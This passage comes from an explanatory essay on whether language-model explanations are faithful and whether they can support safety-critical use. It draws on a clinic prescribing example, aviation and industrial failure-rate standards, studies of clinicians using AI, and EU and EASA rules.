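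The edits can also fail. To check them, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability. It nearly always did for factual questions, but in fewer than half the cases for the fourth task, analogies about capital cities. The supposed ground truth for that task is doubtful, so CC-SHAP's high score of 0.939 for Gemma there means little.

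Dhaini and colleagues found that two recent faithfulness tests can disagree substantially, so the choice of test affects which explanations a researcher would select as the most faithful. Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks where a fixed rule determines the right decision from an intermediate result. The clinic's model, for example, might list the patient's allergies and then choose a drug. The test checks whether the choice fits the list, then edits the list and checks whether the new choice fits the edited version. This can expose a model that ignores its list and chooses directly from the prompt. It can also penalise sensible behaviour, because a model should not follow an edited list that conflicts with the patient's record.

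*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looks for internal features that are active both when the model writes its reasoning and when it predicts the answer directly. The test ablates these features during the direct prediction and measures how much the answer's probability falls. A large fall is evidence that the shared features matter, but not that a reader of the reasoning would correctly understand what they do.

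### Explanations as predictions

Some claims in explanations can be tested by making the change they describe. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied a model that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease. Language models turned its attributions into reports for doctors. Kamalov hid some test results from the complete records of 307 patients, then restored them. If a report claimed that a missing brain scan would change the prediction, restoring the scan tested the claim. Such claims were correct in only 27% to 41% of cases. When a program checked them against the prediction model and had the reports corrected, accuracy rose to 69% for language models with downloadable weights and to 99.9% for a proprietary one.

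The attributions also gave 12% to 23% of their total weight to tests that the patient had supposedly never had. The prediction model fills these gaps with substitute values, such as averages, and uses them in its calculations. An attribution that gives them weight may therefore describe the computation correctly, although Kamalov regards it as unfaithful. It may still mislead a doctor who thinks it refers to the patient's own results.

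Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this approach into a definition. Whoever makes a claim of faithfulness must first name the permitted interventions, such as hiding a token, and a tolerance ξ. The explanation is faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires that its scores predict the effect of every permitted intervention:

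| observed change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

The test is valid only if the model's training included such interventions. Otherwise, the model may just be reacting to strange input. This approach makes faithfulness testable by narrowing it to whether an explanation correctly predicts the results of a stated set of experiments, rather than whether it captures the model's true reasons.

An explanation's scores can be perfectly faithful for one set of interventions and badly wrong for a slightly larger set. For model A and the note "no amoxicillin allergy", hiding "no" raises the risk from 0 to 1, and hiding "amoxicillin" changes nothing. If each word's score is the change measured when that word is hidden, the scores predict every single removal perfectly, because they are the results of those removals. Added together, they predict a rise of 1 when both words are hidden, but the actual risk for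 "allergy" alone is 0.

### A model built to pass

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that explanations of ordinary models fail because nobody trained those models to support them. They designed Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to meet the conditions. It is trained to fill in hidden tokens, so a prompt with a hidden word resembles its training data, which makes input attributions valid.

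Just before the output, the model's final vector passes through a layer of named concepts. The logit of each possible next token y is a sum:

logit(y) = Σ contribution of each concept + remainder

Suppose "antibiotics" adds 2.0 to the logit of "doxycycline", "drug allergy" adds 1.5, and the remainder adds 0.5. The logit is 4.0, and switching off "drug allergy" lowers it to 2.5. The drop matches the contribution of "drug allergy" exactly (ξ = 0) because nothing after this layer can interact with the concepts before the logit is computed.

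Their full definition of an inherently interpretable model also requires that the concepts be part of the computation that produces the output, that each concept's description be accurate, and that the concepts together account for at least a stated share of the prediction. A remainder of 3.5 out of 4.0 would leave most of the logit unexplained.

The drawbacks seem moderate. The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters, but Madsen and colleagues also had to label more than a trillion tokens of text with a library of over 33,000 concepts. They trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of training with less computing power. In a more controlled comparison, they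 trained models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computing power, and report a small penalty that stayed fixed with scale. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B, so it's unknown whether this holds for the largest models.

Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. In Steerling-8B, the perfect agreement follows from algebra and covers only the last step. It doesn't explain how the earlier layers activate "drug allergy", or why they might fail to do so for a patient who writes that antibiotics give her hives. A concept can also contain more than its name suggests, such as Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of switching the concept off, but a reader wouldn't realize that this also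 removed information about gender. Madsen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers specified questions about the model and doesn't make the whole model understandable.

### What a good score supports

A win rate of 92% means that, when the other words were deleted, the words the explanation selected preserved more of the model's confidence than 46 of 50 random sets of the same size. This shows that the explanation is faithful only if the effects of deletion reflect how the model processed the intact text. That assumption is more credible if replacing the other words instead of deleting them gives a similar result. A poor score doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because the altered text may have confused the model.

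The clinic could avoid most of the problem by choosing changes that produce ordinary prompts, such as replacing one listed allergy with another. This works for any model, without special training. The clinic could ask for explanations that predict what the model would recommend after such a change, then make the change and check the prediction. If it tested 300 randomly chosen cases and every prediction was correct, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of these explanations would mispredict the effect of a changed allergy on similar prompts.

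## What safety-critical use requires and what explanations add

Regulators limit how often a system itself may fail, and for the worst failures their limits are many orders of magnitude below 1%. If fewer than 1% of a model's explanations mispredicted its behaviour, the explanations would be good, but this would not show that the model is safe to rely on.

### How rarely a critical system may fail

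Aviation regulators classify failures by their consequences. The US FAA's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of each such failure should be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. For failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people other than the crew, the limit is 10⁻⁷. In general, no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable.

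The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* recounts that aircraft in the 1970s had about four accidents per million hours, and perhaps a tenth of them involved aircraft systems. The new target was less than one such accident per ten million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one per billion hours. Even at this rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

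Industrial plants often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety functions such as emergency shutdown. It defines four safety integrity levels (SIL), each of which limits how often a function may fail. For a function that a plant needs at most once a year, the limit is on the probability that it fails when needed. According to a manual from the equipment manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, that probability must be below one in 10 at SIL 1 and below one in 10,000 at SIL 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the limit is on the number of failures per hour.

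### What a test without failures can show

The clinic's 10,000 good answers ruled out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 0.03%. For n independent trials, the same calculation gives a general upper bound on the failure rate p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For a system that runs continuously, n is the number of hours tested instead of the number of trials. To show that failures happen less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The table applies the rule to IEC 61508.

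| Level | Failure probability per demand, below | Demands needed without failure | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Hours needed without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The second column is for functions like a shutdown valve, which may sit idle for years. The clinic's test would be good enough for SIL 3 by that column alone, but at one failure per 1,000 uses, a model that answers a million prompts a year would give 1,000 bad answers in that year.

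Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot practically establish the very low failure rates required of aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior beliefs. If the observer starts with no information and sees a program run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only 50%. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably last a million hours must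 already have expected it to last nearly that long.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing improved the mean time to failure less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Strictly speaking, a fixed program is a new program, since the fix may have introduced another fault, and the same applies to a language model each time its developer updates it.

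### Testing a language model faster than it is used

Both papers are mainly about real-time control software, and language models are easier to test than such software in one respect. Butler and Finelli show that testing time falls sharply if a system receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing in their aircraft example would take 1.3 years. Ashmore (*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, 2014) likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

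To show that its model fails on fewer than one prompt in a billion, the clinic would need three billion prompts without a failure. Servers that answer 100 prompts a second would take about a year to run them. If the answers are drug codes, a program can compare each one with the allergy list. If they are free text, a doctor reading one answer a minute without a break would need 5,700 years to check them.

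The larger problem is that the 3/n rule holds only if the test prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as future prompts. A clinic that receives a million prompts a year would take 3,000 years to collect enough real prompts. It could generate them instead, but then the result would apply only to the generator's prompts, which may never include the odd phrasings that cause failures.

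Patients and medicines also change. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 gives an allergy by brand name, and that the model fails on 1% of those prompts and on no others. Its overall failure rate is one in a million, and it would probably pass a test with 100,000 prompts. If a new form then asks patients for brand names and a tenth of prompts contain one, the failure rate rises to one in 1,000, although the model is the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An attacker who searches for bad prompts is even worse, because a failure rate averaged over ordinary prompts does not apply to prompts chosen to make the model fail.

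### Asking several models

The clinic could instead ask three models and take the majority answer. If each model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and their failures were independent, at least two would fail together on about

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million

Engineers get very reliable hardware from ordinary parts by using redundant copies that fail independently. Butler and Finelli explain why independence is a bad assumption for software. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

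One reason models fail together is that some inputs are hard for every system, as Littlewood and Strigini emphasise. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so an unusual brand name for amoxicillin may well cause all three to fail. If a tenth of each model's failures came from such prompts, the majority answer would be wrong on at least one prompt in 10,000, over 30 times the rate that independence predicts. Measuring how often the models fail together takes as much testing as measuring the combined system's failure rate directly.

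### What an explanation would have to do

A faithfulness score measures how accurately an explanation reports the reasons for a model's answer, not how often the model fails. If the model recommends amoxicillin because the prompt mentions a sinus infection, an explanation that gives this reason is perfectly faithful, even if the drug is dangerous for that patient. Each explanation also covers only one answer.

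Explanations can still make the clinic safer if someone uses them to stop bad answers. Let p be the share of answers that are dangerous and c the share of those that a doctor catches. Then the share that reaches patients is

p × (1 − c)

If a model gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 times and the doctor using it catches 90% of those errors, one answer in 10,000 does harm. Reducing that to one in a million would require the doctor to catch 99.9% of the errors. Showing an explanation improves safety only if it helps the doctor catch more errors. It can also reduce safety, because a convincing reason for a wrong answer may stop the doctor from checking.

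Few people can catch 99.9% of errors for long. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, but it lets manufacturers rely on a pilot's corrective action if the warning is easy to recognise and the workload is not excessive. Reading a paragraph of medical reasoning for each of hundreds of patients is much harder than responding to a warning light.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

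Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) measured something close to c in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. Some clinicians then saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and some of that group also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

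| Help from AI | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test favoured the heat maps, because the biases were blatant and the maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

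Explanations in fluent English may lead people to rely on a model's wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Adding explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

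However, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people solving hard mazes with an AI's help accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. This suggests that explanations help when checking them takes less effort than solving the problem again. For example, a doctor can check "the record lists a penicillin allergy, and amoxicillin is a penicillin" in seconds, but she can't do the same with "doxycycline has a favourable profile for this patient" because it gives no specific facts to check.

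None of these studies measured error rates close to one in a million, and most participants in the two language model studies were not professionals making decisions about real patients. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that adding explanations to an unreliable model will produce a reliable system.

### The case for using a model that needs no explanation

Cynthia Rudin's (2019) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues against relying on post-hoc explanations for such decisions. A simple explanation that matched the original model on every input could replace it, so if people still need the original, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. People who rely on it then have reason to distrust both the explanation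 and the model.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, she reports that simple models often do as well as complicated ones. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
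- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

On data from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. Anyone can read the rules, see that they treat young men differently from young women, and argue about whether that is acceptable.

This argument is persuasive for tabular data, but no existing rule list can process a patient's own description of her symptoms. Language models designed to be interpretable, such as Steerling-8B, expose only part of their computation. Still, the clinic may not need a language model for the whole decision. The model could turn the patient's text into a list of complaints and allergies, and the patient could confirm the list, where a mistake would be easy to notice. The clinic could then select the drug using a published table, and a doctor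 could inspect every rule in it.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations. A heat map over a chest X-ray shows which part of the image the model relied on, but not which feature in that part mattered. A doctor will tend to assume it was the feature she would have looked for. Their solution, unlike Rudin's, is to validate the model's performance carefully. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

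Trials measure averages, however, and some uses of explanations, such as finding faults, have little to do with averages. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that seemed to recognise COVID-19 in X-rays but did much worse on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps helped show why by highlighting text markers and other features outside the lungs. Such a map can be useful without being perfectly faithful, because researchers can test what it suggests. The clinic could likewise use an explanation to help choose what to vary in its tests.

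Explanations also help people appeal decisions. A patient who learns that the clinic refused her amoxicillin because of a recorded allergy can reply that the record belongs to someone else. If the explanation is false, though, she would waste effort correcting a record that had no effect on the decision. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful to developers and auditors, but they object to using them as reassurance about an individual patient. The experiments with clinicians support this objection.

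### How engineers and doctors get assurance without explanations

Aviation has never found a way to measure one-in-a-billion failure rates for software. *Design for Validation* recounts that when Britain's regulator certified the Airbus A320, its head of avionics admitted that the agency could not fully verify the aircraft's software. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, in which the manufacturer writes down all the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more damage. This process provides evidence about how people built the software but does not yield a failure rate.

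Formal verification is hard to apply to a language model because no part of the weights corresponds to a particular requirement. Small networks are a partial exception, since a verifier can prove properties of networks the size of those in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, if someone can state the properties precisely.

Another method is to limit the damage that any one part can do. Under the FAA's guidance, designers assume that each part will fail, and use backups, isolation and warnings so that the aircraft survives. The clinic's filter for listed drugs follows this principle. If the model recommended a listed drug once in 1,000 prompts and the filter independently missed one in 10,000 such answers, a dangerous answer would get through once in ten million prompts.

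The FAA also requires designers to consider failures with a common cause. For example, if a receptionist forgets to record an allergy, the model and the filter can both fail because they work from the same incomplete record. If one record in 1,000 is incomplete, the true rate of joint failure could be thousands of times higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities. Asking the patient about allergies again at the pharmacy would do more for safety than improving either program.

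Medicine relies more on trials, which measure what happens to patients when people use the whole system. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lancet* a randomised trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

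This is much better evidence that the system helps patients on average than any explanation could give. But it applies only to that software, in that screening programme, with radiologists making the decisions. By the 3/n rule, even a trial of 106,000 women could not rule out a harm that affects one in 50,000. A language model would be much harder to test this way if it answered questions on any subject and its developer updated it every few months. Restricting its use to a few well-defined tasks would make a trial more practical.

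### What the law and aviation rules ask of explanations

The European Union's AI Act has two main provisions on explaining decisions. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that give the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. Article 86 gives people who are seriously affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

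Neither article requires access to the decision path in any technical sense or sets a minimum score for faithfulness. An employer could probably satisfy much of Article 86 by explaining that a model ranked the applicants, that a manager interviewed the top ten, and which qualifications counted. This explanation is useful to a rejected applicant, and the employer can give most of it without knowing how the model works. Article 86 covers only listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The clinic's patient could not rely on Article 86 because an ordinary drug recommendation is not listed.

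The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it is less clear that the delay covers it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) treats explainability as one part of a larger case for trusting an AI system. The case also includes control of the training data, monitoring after deployment, and evidence that the system works reliably within its declared operating conditions. The level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. EASA states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

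Most of this is not yet binding. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025, in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 13. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A further proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that extends to advanced automation, where a system may operate with little or no human intervention.

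EASA suggests that an AI tool an aviation organisation uses in its own work may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool would need approval at a level that matches the risk. By that standard, the clinic's model could be fairly unreliable as long as something else checked every drug it recommended. An explanation would count as a check only if it let someone establish that the recommendation was right.
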